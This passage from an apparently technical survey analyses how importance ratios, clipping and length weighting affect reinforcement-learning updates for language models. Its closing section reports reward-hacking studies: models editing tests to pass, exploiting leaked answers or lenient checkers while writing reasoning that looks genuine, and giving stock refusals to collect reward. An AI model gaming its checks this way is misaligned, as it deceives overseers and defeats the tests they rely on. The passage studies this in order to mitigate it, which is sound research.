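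The limits could also be much wider than usual. With clipping alone and a range of 0.4 to 3, the model learned faster and training remained stable. When the model trained only on responses from its initial version, it also learned faster, but training was less stable.

Yao and colleagues explain this by deriving the REINFORCE update without assuming anything about which policy wrote the responses. They start from the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty, with strength $\tau$, for moving away from the current policy $\pi_t$. For any two responses to a prompt, this ideal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

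$$R_1-R_2=\tau\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

One can train the policy towards this equality by penalising the squared difference between its two sides over all pairs of responses in a group. The first gradient step on that penalty is proportional to $\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$, where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward. This is REINFORCE with a group baseline and no importance ratio. On this view, off-policy training most needs a limit on how much the policy changes, and clipping provides one.

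The derivation doesn't guarantee a good result on all data, as the paper's own example shows. Three actions have rewards 0, 0.8 and 1, and the behaviour policy chooses them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average reward of 0.58. Without ratios, the update raises the second action's score by $0.6\times0.22=0.132$ and the third's by only $0.1\times0.42=0.042$, so the policy ends up choosing the second action even though the third is best. If the current policy chooses all three equally often, its average reward is 0.6, and weighting by the ratio would raise the second action's score by 0.067 and the third's by 0.133. The ratio matters here because the behaviour policy heavily favours one action and is far from the current policy.

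In the language-model runs, most surviving tokens probably had ratios close to 1, so multiplying by them changed little. These weights can matter when the data is much staler. The smaller model tested by Li, Zhou and Lan finished far worse with no correction than with capped token-level ratios.

The experiment is also relevant to GSPO, because $M\,A\,g$ is almost what one would get by combining GSPO's weights, which are nearly always close to 1, with GRPO's clipping. If that combination performs like GRPO, then GSPO's advantage over GRPO probably comes from which tokens it removes rather than how it weights the rest. Yao and colleagues suspect that GSPO's weight is also unnecessary, and report preliminary results that support this. But the main tests used small models without experts, where the extreme token ratios that GSPO was designed to suppress are less common.

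## How ratios and length weights distribute credit

Clipping determines which tokens stay in the update, and the weights on those tokens determine how much each one contributes. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions produced a result. A shared advantage does not help solve this problem within a single response. If a proof succeeds, a mistake that the model made on line three and corrected on line nine gets the same positive advantage as the decisive step.

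Averaging over many responses separates useful steps from filler. Suppose half the responses to a prompt succeed, with an advantage of $+1$ for success and $-1$ for failure. A comma that has no effect on the outcome gets $+1$ half the time and $-1$ the other half, so its updates cancel on average. Now suppose half the responses contain a certain step, and 60 percent of those succeed, compared with 40 percent of the rest. That step gets an average advantage of $+0.2$, but each advantage is either $+1$ or $-1$, so the average is noisy in a small group. In a group of eight, about four responses contain the step, and their average has a standard error of about 0.5. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 100 responses with the step.

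So the shared advantage credits tokens in the right direction on average, but with a lot of noise, and most of the noise falls on filler because most tokens are filler. GRPO then multiplies that advantage by the token's importance ratio and divides it by the response's length.

### The ratio as a token weight

*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) examines what the token-level ratio does when every token in a response has the same advantage $A_i$. An unclipped token contributes $\rho_{i,t}A_i\,g_{i,t}$ to the gradient, where $g_{i,t}$ is the gradient of its log-probability. Maximising the token's log-probability with a fixed weight of $\rho_{i,t}A_i$ would give the same gradient, so the ratio acts as a weight on the token's update. Two tokens with ratios of 1.1 and 0.9 therefore get weights of $1.1A_i$ and $0.9A_i$, regardless of how much each contributed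 to the answer. In PPO, each token also has its own advantage, which can outweigh this difference.

Therefore, in a successful response, the tokens that have become likelier since sampling get the strongest reinforcement, up to the clipping limit, and those that have become less likely get the weakest. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, its weight is only 1/9. Wang and colleagues consider this backwards, because the tokens that lag behind need the largest increase. They describe a loop in which tokens that are already likely gain probability, get larger weights and gain more. They don't object to the weighting in failed responses, where the largest weights push down the tokens that are still likely.

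I don't think the algebra supports their conclusion that, under a shared advantage, the ratio mainly allocates credit and no longer corrects the distribution. If a token's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, its weight of 1.2 only gives it the extra reinforcement it would have received on fresh data by being sampled more often. Policy gradients in general have this feedback loop, which the ratio preserves on stale data and equal weights weaken.

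### Setting every ratio to 1

Whether the correction is worth having is a question for experiments. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with four updates per batch, once with ordinary GRPO and once with every ratio weight set to 1. In a third run they replaced the token-level ratios of successful responses with each response's average ratio. Their own method, ASPO, inverts those ratios instead. Accuracy in percent was:

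| Weights | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level ratios (GRPO) | 43.4 | 35.5 | 61.6 |
| All ratios set to 1 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 63.5 |
| Response averages in successes | 46.5 | 42.3 | 64.0 |
| Inverted ratios in successes (ASPO) | 50.5 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

Wang and colleagues call the first two results comparable. GRPO peaked slightly earlier and then stopped improving. Without the ratios, entropy fell more slowly, the model repeated itself less, and it stayed closer to the reference model. They report no repeat runs, so the 1.9-point difference could be due to chance, but the ratios brought no visible benefit.

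In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found much the same on the Countdown puzzle, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and two updates per batch. Over 300 steps, removing GRPO's ratio weight while keeping its clipping barely affected stability and made learning only marginally worse. Training also stayed stable when they made the same change to DAPO, Dr. GRPO (a variant that doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation) and GSPO, whose weight Yao and colleagues had already suspected was unnecessary. Ahmadian and colleagues had removed both the clipping and the ratio without harm when training on human preferences, but their policy moved slowly and clipping had affected less than 5 percent of the loss per batch.

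All of these experiments used fairly fresh data. They support dropping the weight when developers resample every few updates, but they are weak evidence about much older data. On such data, Li, Zhou and Lan's smaller model did far better with capped ratios than with no ratios.

### Can an average ratio of 1.0004 matter?

Wang and colleagues argue that the ratios speed up entropy loss by slightly favouring the reinforcement of successes over the suppression of failures. The average ratio of a response was about 1.0004, slightly higher for successful responses than for failed ones. In their account, this small preference accumulates over many tokens and updates until its effect is significant.

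Accumulation over many updates can't do that by itself, because the weights of successive updates add rather than multiply. A weight of 1.0004 makes each step 0.04 percent longer, so 1,000 such steps cover the distance of 1,000.4 ordinary ones. The effect could be larger where successes and failures nearly cancel. If successes push a token's score up by 1 and failures push it down by 0.99, making the upward push 0.04 percent larger raises the net push from 0.01 to 0.0104, or by 4 percent, which is still modest unless some feedback in training amplifies it.

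The average is also a poor measure of the ratios' effect, since individual ratios can vary widely around it. At a log-ratio variance of 0.02, the top of the range the Qwen team typically measured, a typical token's weight would differ from 1 by about 14 percent, hundreds of times more than 0.04 percent.

The third run in the table is close to a direct test, because it replaces each successful response's ratios with their average. This keeps the preference for successes but removes the variation among tokens. Entropy fell more slowly than in GRPO, and accuracy was higher. This suggests that the variation among tokens did more to make entropy fall faster than the tiny difference in averages did.

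Updates of similar size can also differ in direction. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), the on-policy gradient was 98 percent as large as the off-policy GRPO gradient but pointed about 47 degrees away from it. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio weights, since off-policy training also involves stale responses and clipping.

### Why small weights on surprising tokens can matter

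There is better evidence for feedback in Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, who worked out how each token's update changes entropy. A token's *surprisal* is $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability, and entropy $H$ is the average surprisal at a position. For a small step of size $\eta$ on the scores at one position, they derive

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta}=-A\,\Phi(p),\qquad \Phi(p)=p(\log p+H)-\sum_v\pi_v^2(\log\pi_v+H),$$

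where $p$ is the probability of the sampled token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. $\Phi$ is positive for likely tokens and negative for surprising ones, which gives four cases:

| | Likely token | Surprising token |
|---|---|---|
| Successful response | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Failed response | entropy rises | entropy falls |

With two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.1, $\Phi$ is 0.040 for the common one and $-0.356$ for the rare one. Luo and colleagues attribute entropy collapse largely to likely tokens outnumbering unlikely ones in successful responses, since reinforcing likely tokens lowers entropy. But they also prove that $\Phi$ averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy. In this example, nine draws of the common token lower entropy by as much as one draw of the rare token raises it, so the imbalance in numbers alone can't cause the collapse. To first order,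 training on fresh data lowers entropy only when the advantage is correlated with token probability, for example because more likely tokens tend to be right.

Because the opposing effects nearly cancel, a small change in weight can determine whether entropy falls. In the two-token example, suppose the common token makes up 90.1 percent of the choices in successful responses instead of 90 percent. If we consider only those responses, a weight of about 1.011 on the rare token is enough to stop entropy from falling.

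Experiments support Wang and colleagues' suggestion that weights very close to 1 can change the course of training. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, multiplying the advantage of the most surprising tokens in successful responses by 1.01 slowed the loss of entropy. Factors of 1.05 or more made entropy grow, and factors of 2 or more made it diverge. However, 1.01 is 25 times as far from 1 as 1.0004, and these runs applied it only to tokens chosen for their effect on entropy.

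The ratios also can't be the only cause of entropy collapse. The baseline in this study made one update per batch, so every ratio stayed at 1 apart from engine mismatch, yet its entropy still approached zero within about 1,000 steps.

In its default form, STARE applies a weight of 1.1 to the most surprising tenth of the tokens in successful responses, and only while average entropy is below 0.3 nats. After 4,000 steps, the model trained with STARE scored 44.2 percent on AIME 2024, against 37.1 for the baseline. A fixed cutoff, which weights every token with a probability below 0.1, reached only 38.9. Neither cutoff identifies which surprising tokens helped the answer.

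### Inverting the weights

ASPO, short for Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization, has three steps:

1. Remove tokens by GRPO's usual clipping rule.
2. In successful responses, replace each remaining ratio $\rho$ with $1/\rho$. Failed responses keep the ordinary ratio.
3. Cap very large inverted weights but keep the tokens' gradients. Without this cap, the gradients exploded in Wang and colleagues' test.

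The second step uses the stop-gradient operator again:

$$\hat\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\pi_\theta}{\operatorname{sg}[\pi_\theta^2]},$$

where both probabilities are those of token $t$ given its prefix. This has the value $1/\rho_{i,t}$ and the gradient $(1/\rho_{i,t})\,g_{i,t}$. A token in a successful response with a ratio of 0.5 gets a weight of 2 instead of 0.5.

A small calculation suggests another reason why this might stabilise training. Suppose the behaviour policy chose between tokens A and B with equal probability, the current policy chooses A 55 percent of the time, and the choice has no effect on the reward. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, within the clipping range. Half the responses succeed, with advantages of $+1$ and $-1$ as before. The average push on A's score is:

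| Weights | From a successful response | From a failed response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratios | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All equal to 1 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| ASPO | −0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |

Under ASPO, the model drifts back towards the even split that the behaviour policy used, even though neither token is better. In general, when all advantages are $+1$, the average update with inverted weights descends the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, apart from clipping and the cap. ASPO therefore implicitly penalises moving away from the behaviour policy. The slower entropy loss fits this explanation and the one about lagging tokens equally well, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

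On the six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ASPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.8 | 53.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 61.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7 | 63.3 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.3 | 68.8 | 71.8 |

ASPO learned more slowly than GRPO at first but overtook it later. On Qwen3-4B, setting the ratios to 1 also produced more than half of ASPO's 3.4-point lead. The extra randomness didn't increase the share of competition problems that model solved at least once in 64 attempts, which was identical for ASPO and GRPO on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

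The 1.5-billion-parameter result may depend on the setup. Luo and colleagues quote results from other papers in which ASPO averages 48.9 percent on that model and GRPO averages 53.9 percent. ASPO scores 74.6 on MATH500 there, well below the 85.7 listed for the untrained model, so the training or evaluation settings probably differed.

Zhang and colleagues propose LGPO, which limits training on confident text without using a ratio. It drops any response whose tokens have a geometric-mean probability above about 0.86 under the current policy. On four mathematics benchmarks, two small models trained with LGPO averaged 26.0 and 34.0 percent, compared with 25.5 and 33.0 percent with GRPO. Training also took about 18 percent less time because the software no longer recomputed the old probabilities.

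### What equal weights leave unsolved

With equal weights, a token's share of the credit no longer depends on how much its probability has recently changed. But equal weights don't correct for individual tokens sampled from an older policy, and they still reinforce a comma as strongly as the decisive step.

Inverting the ratios, as ASPO does, can give more credit to mistakes in successful responses. A successful response may contain an arithmetic slip that the model later repaired. If most other responses with that slip failed, training will have made the slip less likely, perhaps lowering its ratio to 0.8. In the successful response, GRPO gives the slip a weight of 0.8, equal weighting gives it 1, and ASPO gives it 1.25. A low ratio shows that a token has become less likely, but the reason could be too little reinforcement or a justified correction.

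Finding the influential tokens requires knowing how tokens affect one another. *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much an update on one token changes the probability of the correct responses in its group. For each token in those responses, it multiplies the similarity between the model's internal representations at that token and at the updated one by the similarity between its prediction errors there, then adds up the results. Most tokens score near zero, and a few score very high or very low, in both correct and incorrect responses. Training only on the tokens with large scores performed about as well as GRPO on all tokens.

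This shows that most of the tokens were dispensable for the update, which equal weighting could not show. It doesn't quite show which steps led to the reward, because the score measures influence on the probability of correct responses, and a stock phrase that many of them share could rank highly without helping to solve anything. Deng and colleagues also use the sign of the score to choose which tokens to strengthen. Strengthening tokens with positive scores improved the model's single most probable answer, while strengthening those with negative scores improved the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

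### How dividing by length changes the update

Ratio weights usually differ by a few percent, whereas length weights can differ tenfold, and they apply even on fresh data. The two usual rules, which *ARLArena* (2026) sets out alongside some less common ones, are to average over tokens within each response and then over responses, as GRPO does, or to average over all tokens at once, as DAPO does. For a batch with one response of 100 tokens and one of 400, they give:

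| Rule | Weight of each token, short response | Weight of each token, long response | Total weight, short and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over responses | 1/200 | 1/800 | 50% and 50% |
| Average over tokens | 1/500 | 1/500 | 20% and 80% |

REINFORCE sums the token gradients of a response without dividing by its length $|y|$. Dividing by $|y|$ is equivalent to replacing the advantage $A$ with $A/|y|$. With advantages of $+1$ and $-1$, a correct answer then has an effective advantage of $+0.01$ at 100 tokens and $+0.0025$ at 400 tokens, while wrong answers of those lengths have $-0.01$ and $-0.0025$. The update therefore favours shorter answers among correct responses and longer ones among wrong responses. The net effect on length depends on the mix of successes and failures, and on whether longer reasoning makes success more likely.

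Averaging over tokens removes the preference within a batch, because the divisor is the same for every response. A few very long responses can then supply most of the update.

### Removing the length division from GSPO

GSPO also divides by length. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that this biases response length more in GSPO than in GRPO. With a wider upper clipping limit, GSPO discards more failed responses than successful ones, so successful responses dominate the update. Dividing by length reinforces the shorter successful responses more strongly, and too few failed responses remain to balance this by penalizing short responses more than long ones.

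The image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct gave longer responses as it trained under GRPO and shorter ones under GSPO, with only the objective changed. Adding a set of harder mathematics problems made responses grow longer under GSPO too. The reward can therefore outweigh the pressure toward shorter responses that the length division creates.

LUSPO multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by the response's length. This cancels GSPO's division by length, so before clipping the response contributes $s_iA_i\sum_t g_{i,t}$ to the gradient. On fresh data $s_i=1$, and this is the REINFORCE sum. On stale data the geometric mean $s_i$ still leaves most of the mismatch between the current and sampling policies uncorrected, so "length-unbiased" doesn't mean that the gradient estimate is unbiased for the gradient of expected reward.

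| Model | GSPO | LUSPO | Response length, GSPO | Response length, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, four benchmarks | 37.3 | 41.3 | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 6,757 | 11,014 |

The larger gain comes mainly from AIME 2025, where LUSPO scored 76.3 percent and GSPO 59.2. The model scored 57.2 before training, so GSPO barely improved it. Some of the gap may therefore reflect an unusually poor GSPO run. LUSPO's answers were also 50 to 60 percent longer. Liu and colleagues treat the added length as a sign of greater ability, but they don't compare the models at equal length, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from writing more.

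On six benchmarks with images, LUSPO averaged 45.6 percent, GRPO 44.0 and GSPO 43.6. On DynaMath, however, LUSPO scored 24.6 and GSPO 25.9, although the paper's table lists the difference as a gain of 0.7. With the harder problems added to the training data, responses no longer shrank under GSPO, but LUSPO still led by 2.3 points on average, so preventing the collapse in length can't fully explain its advantage.

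### When failures are longer than successes

Removing the length division has a side effect that Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, analyse for token averaging. Let a group of $G$ responses contain $k$ successes with average length $\bar T_+$ and $G-k$ failures with average length $\bar T_-$. Using GRPO's advantages for rewards of 1 and 0, the total weights on the two sides are

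$$k\sqrt{\tfrac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar T_+=\sqrt{k(G-k)}\;\bar T_+\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{k(G-k)}\;\bar T_-.$$

Averaging the loss over all tokens gives failures and successes total weights in proportion to their average lengths. If failures are twice as long as successes, suppressing failures gets twice the total weight of reinforcing successes. Averaging over responses instead keeps the two totals equal, but gives each token in a long response less weight.

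Balanced Aggregation averages over tokens separately among the successes and among the failures, then weights the two averages by $k/G$ and $(G-k)/G$. For two successes of 100 and 300 tokens and two failures of 400 and 800 tokens, the responses' shares of the total weight are:

| Rule | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average over responses | 25% and 25% | 25% and 25% |
| Average over tokens | 6% and 19% | 25% and 50% |
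| Balanced Aggregation | 12.5% and 37.5% | 17% and 33% |

Within a group, LUSPO distributes weight as token averaging does, apart from its ratios and clipping. It therefore restores the full weight of long responses, whereas Balanced Aggregation prevents that weight from biasing the update towards failures.

Huang and colleagues call the tilt a bias, but a plain REINFORCE sum has the same tilt and still estimates the gradient of expected reward correctly. They also show that the training loss stays well above zero under token averaging and near zero under the other two rules. This adds little evidence of bias, because with all ratios at 1 the loss is just $-\sum_iA_i|y_i|$ divided by the number of tokens. In the example, it equals $+0.5$ simply because the failures are longer. In practice, the problem is more likely to be noise from a few long failures, which would have to be checked in the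 results.

They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, changing only the averaging rule. The table gives the highest average accuracy on six benchmarks during training, followed by the accuracy at the last step:

| Model and data | Over responses | Over tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8, 34.5 | 36.0, 33.6 | 36.3, 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1, 31.7 | 35.4, 32.9 | 34.2, 33.2 |
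| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5, 44.8 | 48.8, 43.6 | 49.3, 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1, 46.1 | 48.4, 43.5 | 48.8, 46.4 |

Balanced Aggregation had the best peak in two of the four settings and the best final accuracy in three, but only one of those final leads was larger than 0.3 points. Token averaging showed a clearer pattern on Qwen3-1.7B, where it lost about 5 points between its peak and the last step. That model also had the larger gap in length between failures and successes, as the analysis predicts. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B the gap was smaller and lengths varied more, which should favour token averaging over response averaging. Token averaging did better on Polaris but finished behind on DAPO-17k.

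Agent developers have reached similar conclusions from experience. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports instability late in training under token averaging when a batch contained many long failed samples. The system now averages over the tokens in each complete agent run, then over runs, so that a run doesn't gain weight when the software splits it into more training samples. *EviRover* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) averages within each response for a visual search agent, to keep a few unusually long searches from dominating.

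*Learning When to Think* (2026) uses token averaging for the opposite reason. Its model learns to choose between brief and long reasoning modes, and response averaging would give weaker gradients to tokens in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

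## Reward hacking and errors in the objective itself

Perfect credit assignment can still strengthen the wrong behaviour. If a model edits the tests instead of fixing the program, and the grader gives it full marks, any sound training method will make that behaviour more common. This is *reward hacking*, and it is caused by a wrong reward. In *objective-level hacking*, the reward may be right, but distorted token weights add an unintended term to the objective, which training also optimises. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the name to explain why the gap between the generating and training software can widen during a run even though both receive the same weights at every step. A better grader reduces reward hacking but does not correct distorted token weights.

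### The spurious term as a covariance

Engine mismatch gives the simplest case. As before, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{old}}$ are the old weights as the training and generating software run them. Define

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})},\qquad X_{i,t}=\frac{\rho_{i,t}A_i}{G\,|y_i|}.$$

$X_{i,t}$ is one token's term in the GRPO objective without clipping, and $\rho_{i,t}$ here contains only staleness. GRPO is meant to average the sum of these terms over responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, but the responses come from $\mu_{\mathrm{old}}$. Converting the average token by token gives

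$$J'(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[\sum_{i,t}X_{i,t}\Big]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[\sum_{i,t}X_{i,t}\,w_{i,t}\Big].$$

After any prefix, $w_{i,t}$ averages 1 under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. Subtracting the intended objective therefore leaves

$$\Delta J(\theta)\approx\sum_{i,t}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[X_{i,t}(w_{i,t}-1)\big]=\sum_{i,t}\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big(X_{i,t},w_{i,t}\big).$$

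Dong and colleagues attribute the approximation to group advantages, which make the responses in a batch depend on one another. The covariance also leaves out the mismatch in the text before and after each token, as any token-by-token correction does.

This is the same kind of bias as in the earlier example of GSPO's equal weights. When a choice doesn't affect the reward, successes push the training software's probabilities towards the generating software's, and failures push them away. These effects cancel only if advantages average to zero after the particular prefix that precedes the choice.

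The algebra shows that the update is biased, but not why that bias should make the two engines diverge further. Dong and colleagues suggest that fitting such accidental correlations disturbs how the model computes its predictions, and they rely on experiments to support this.

They treat clipping in the same way. Let $\phi_{i,t}$ be 0 for a clipped token and 1 otherwise. Clipping then adds $\mathbb{E}[X_{i,t}(\phi_{i,t}-1)]$ for each token, which one can split into

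$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_{i,t},\phi_{i,t})+\mathbb{E}[X_{i,t}]\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi_{i,t}]-1\big).$$

The second part mostly shrinks the token's term. The covariance can change the direction of the update, because clipping mainly affects rare tokens whose probabilities have just changed.

### Mismatch growth on Qwen3-30B-A3B

In the main experiments, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics. Each step used 128 problems, with 16 responses per problem and at most 8,000 tokens per response, and included four updates. They measured mismatch as the standard deviation of $1/w_{i,t}$ over all tokens in a step.

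The first experiment compared GRPO with and without *truncated importance sampling* (TIS), which multiplies each token's term by $1/w_{i,t}$ up to a cap. TIS corrects the objective without changing either engine, so it can affect later mismatch only through the updates. With TIS, mismatch grew much more slowly, entropy fell more slowly and validation accuracy was higher. Mismatch still grew, which suggests that the initial mismatch was not the only cause of the growth.

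Next they varied GRPO's upper clipping limit, kept the lower one at 0.2, and added a GSPO run for comparison. The share clipped, in percent, was:

| Clipping | Step 4 | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level, upper limit 0.28 | 0.150 | 0.115 | 0.126 |
| Token-level, upper limit 0.24 | 0.192 | 0.181 | 0.284 |
| Token-level, upper limit 0.20 | 0.237 | 0.263 | 0.349 |
| Sequence-level (GSPO) | 15.3 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

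Mismatch grew faster when token-level clipping was stronger. GSPO clipped between 24 and about 100 times as much yet showed no abnormal growth, so the amount of clipping can't explain the growth. Dong and colleagues think the difference arises because GSPO removes all the tokens of a response together, while GRPO clips tokens individually.

This comparison is only indirect evidence for that explanation. GSPO also replaces the token-level ratios with nearly equal weights, so the two methods differ in more than their clipping. Park and colleagues found that a tighter upper limit within GRPO also lowers entropy, which could affect mismatch in another way. Dong and colleagues report no repeat runs for any setting.

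### Injecting the distortion deliberately

In a more direct test, Dong and colleagues took GSPO, which had been stable, and distorted its objective by multiplying the term for every token with a probability below 0.1 by a constant $\delta$, leaving the other tokens unchanged. With $\delta$ at 1.2, 2 or 3, mismatch began to grow, and it grew faster for larger values. Accuracy then deteriorated and did not recover. Setting $\delta=0$, which removes these low-probability tokens from the update, also made mismatch grow.

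As a control, they multiplied each token's term by independent random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and mismatch did not grow abnormally. This noise is about as large as the weakest distortion, a 20 percent increase for rare tokens, but it does not depend on which token the model chose. They conclude that the damage comes from bias rather than variance. This holds at the one noise level they tried, but much noisier weights could still cause problems.

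They also tracked the sum of $A_i(\phi_{i,t}-1)$ over a batch, with the injected weight in place of $\phi$. For $\delta=2$, this is the total advantage of the rare tokens. It stayed flat in ordinary GSPO and rose in the distorted run, as expected if training were exploiting the extra term.

A shift toward rare tokens may have added to the growth in mismatch, but it can't account for all of it. The engines disagree most about rare tokens, so overall mismatch rises when the model chooses more of them, even if the engines agree as well as before on any given kind of token. Entropy did rise sharply in the runs with extra weight on rare tokens. But mismatch increased noticeably before entropy looked unusual, and in the plain GRPO run mismatch grew while entropy fell.

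The injected runs are good evidence that weights tied to token probability can make mismatch grow. They are weaker evidence that this happens in ordinary GRPO, because Dong and colleagues computed the spurious signal only for the injected weights and never measured the covariance in the runs where mismatch and clipping distorted the weights. Dong and colleagues checked answers mechanically throughout and tracked quantities such as accuracy, entropy and gradient size. They did not test whether distorted weights make a model cheat, refuse requests or take shortcuts, so the "hacking" in the name is an analogy.

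Dong and colleagues propose that a feedback loop makes collapse in mixture-of-experts models so hard to reverse. The generating software is more likely to sample a rare token when it overestimates the token's probability, so $1/w_{i,t}$ tends to lie below 1 for sampled rare tokens, and it fell further as training went on. A wider gap distorts the weights of rare tokens more, which widens the gap again.

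A smaller set of runs on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a dense model, showed the same pattern but a much smaller effect. Mismatch under GRPO rose from 0.0106 to 0.0108, while in the larger model it rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 over the same range of updates. Both TIS and sequence-level clipping reduced the growth, and injecting weights with $\delta=3$ caused mismatch to grow and lowered accuracy.

### When the reward is wrong

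Correcting the importance weights would not fix a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this failure, known as reward hacking, relative to a *base policy*, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The *proxy reward*, which training optimises, must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, since otherwise nobody would have chosen it. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In one of the paper's simulations, average vehicle speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving. The trained controller raised average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so that traffic already on the highway moved freely while everyone else waited.

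Language models find similar loopholes quickly. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) planted several in mathematics and programming tasks. One disguised the correct answer as the problem's ID number, another made the checker accept any negative number, and a third passed any program containing the keyword "else". Models learned to use them, often while writing out reasoning that looked genuine. When any negative number was accepted, some models worked through the problem as usual and then added a minus sign to the result.

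In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the leaked-answer loophole. The proxy reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the leak, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. Restricting the gradient to weight-space directions learned from a short period of clean training kept the true reward above 0.5 for both passes. The study did not vary the likelihood ratio.

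Wang and colleagues trained most of their models with RLOO, the REINFORCE variant whose baseline is the mean reward of the other responses. They saw the same trend when they repeated the experiment with GRPO, so hacking doesn't depend on one particular algorithm, though its speed and extent might.

### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO on an exploitable reward

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three algorithms using Qwen3-VL models that answer questions about images. The reward was easy to exploit, since one exact refusal sentence earned $+5$, any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned $+1$, and everything else earned $-1$, with a further penalty for length. A much larger model then judged whether each response was a hack, such as a stock refusal of a harmless question.

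Across model sizes, 48 to 53 percent of responses were hacked with GRPO and 67 to 68 percent with RLOO. With DAPO, the share fell from 67.2 percent at 2 billion parameters to 48.5 percent at 4 billion and 45.5 percent at 8 billion. GRPO was clearly the most resistant to hacking at the smallest size, but DAPO was slightly more resistant than GRPO at the largest.

These results don't isolate the effect of the ratio's granularity, because none of the three settings used a sequence-level ratio. The RLOO runs computed advantages differently and moved the penalty for diverging from the reference model into the reward. The DAPO runs averaged the loss over tokens differently. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement with scale to its separate upper and lower clipping limits, but the settings they list for DAPO contain a single clipping value of 0.2, so it's unclear whether the limits differed.

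The advantages alone could explain a good part of the gap between GRPO and RLOO. Suppose one of eight responses contains the refusal template and gets $+5$, while the other seven get $-1$. Leaving aside the length penalty, RLOO gives the refusal an advantage of $5-(-1)=6$. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which reduces the advantage to 2.65. With the same learning rate and penalty coefficient, RLOO therefore weights the newly found template more than twice as heavily as GRPO does. Yao and colleagues similarly explain the gap by suggesting that GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards.

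Changing the reward also made a large difference to the hacking rate. In a separate set of GRPO runs, a reward based mainly on whether the model refused led to hacking in 42.6 percent of the 2-billion-parameter model's responses. Adding a comparison with a reference answer reduced this to 25.5 percent. Adding a keyword check for objects in the image then raised it to 27.7 percent, since a model could pass the check by naming objects without using them.

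### The first reinforcements of a rare exploit

No published experiment appears to have traced one exploit through its first few updates under different importance ratios. For now, the results can only be inferred from the update rules.

Suppose a coding model has a 1 percent chance of writing the token that begins an edit to the test file, and every response that edits the file passes. On a hard problem, one of eight responses edits the file and passes, while the other seven leave it alone and fail. Under GRPO, the exploit gets an advantage of $+2.65$ and each of the other responses gets $-0.38$. If four of those seven had passed, the exploit's advantage would have been only $+0.77$. An exploit therefore gets the largest advantage on problems the model can't yet solve, whether the importance ratio is token-level or sequence-level.

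GRPO and GSPO reinforce an exploit identically in the first update on a batch, because the two methods are equivalent on fresh data (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). They begin to differ at the next update from the same batch.

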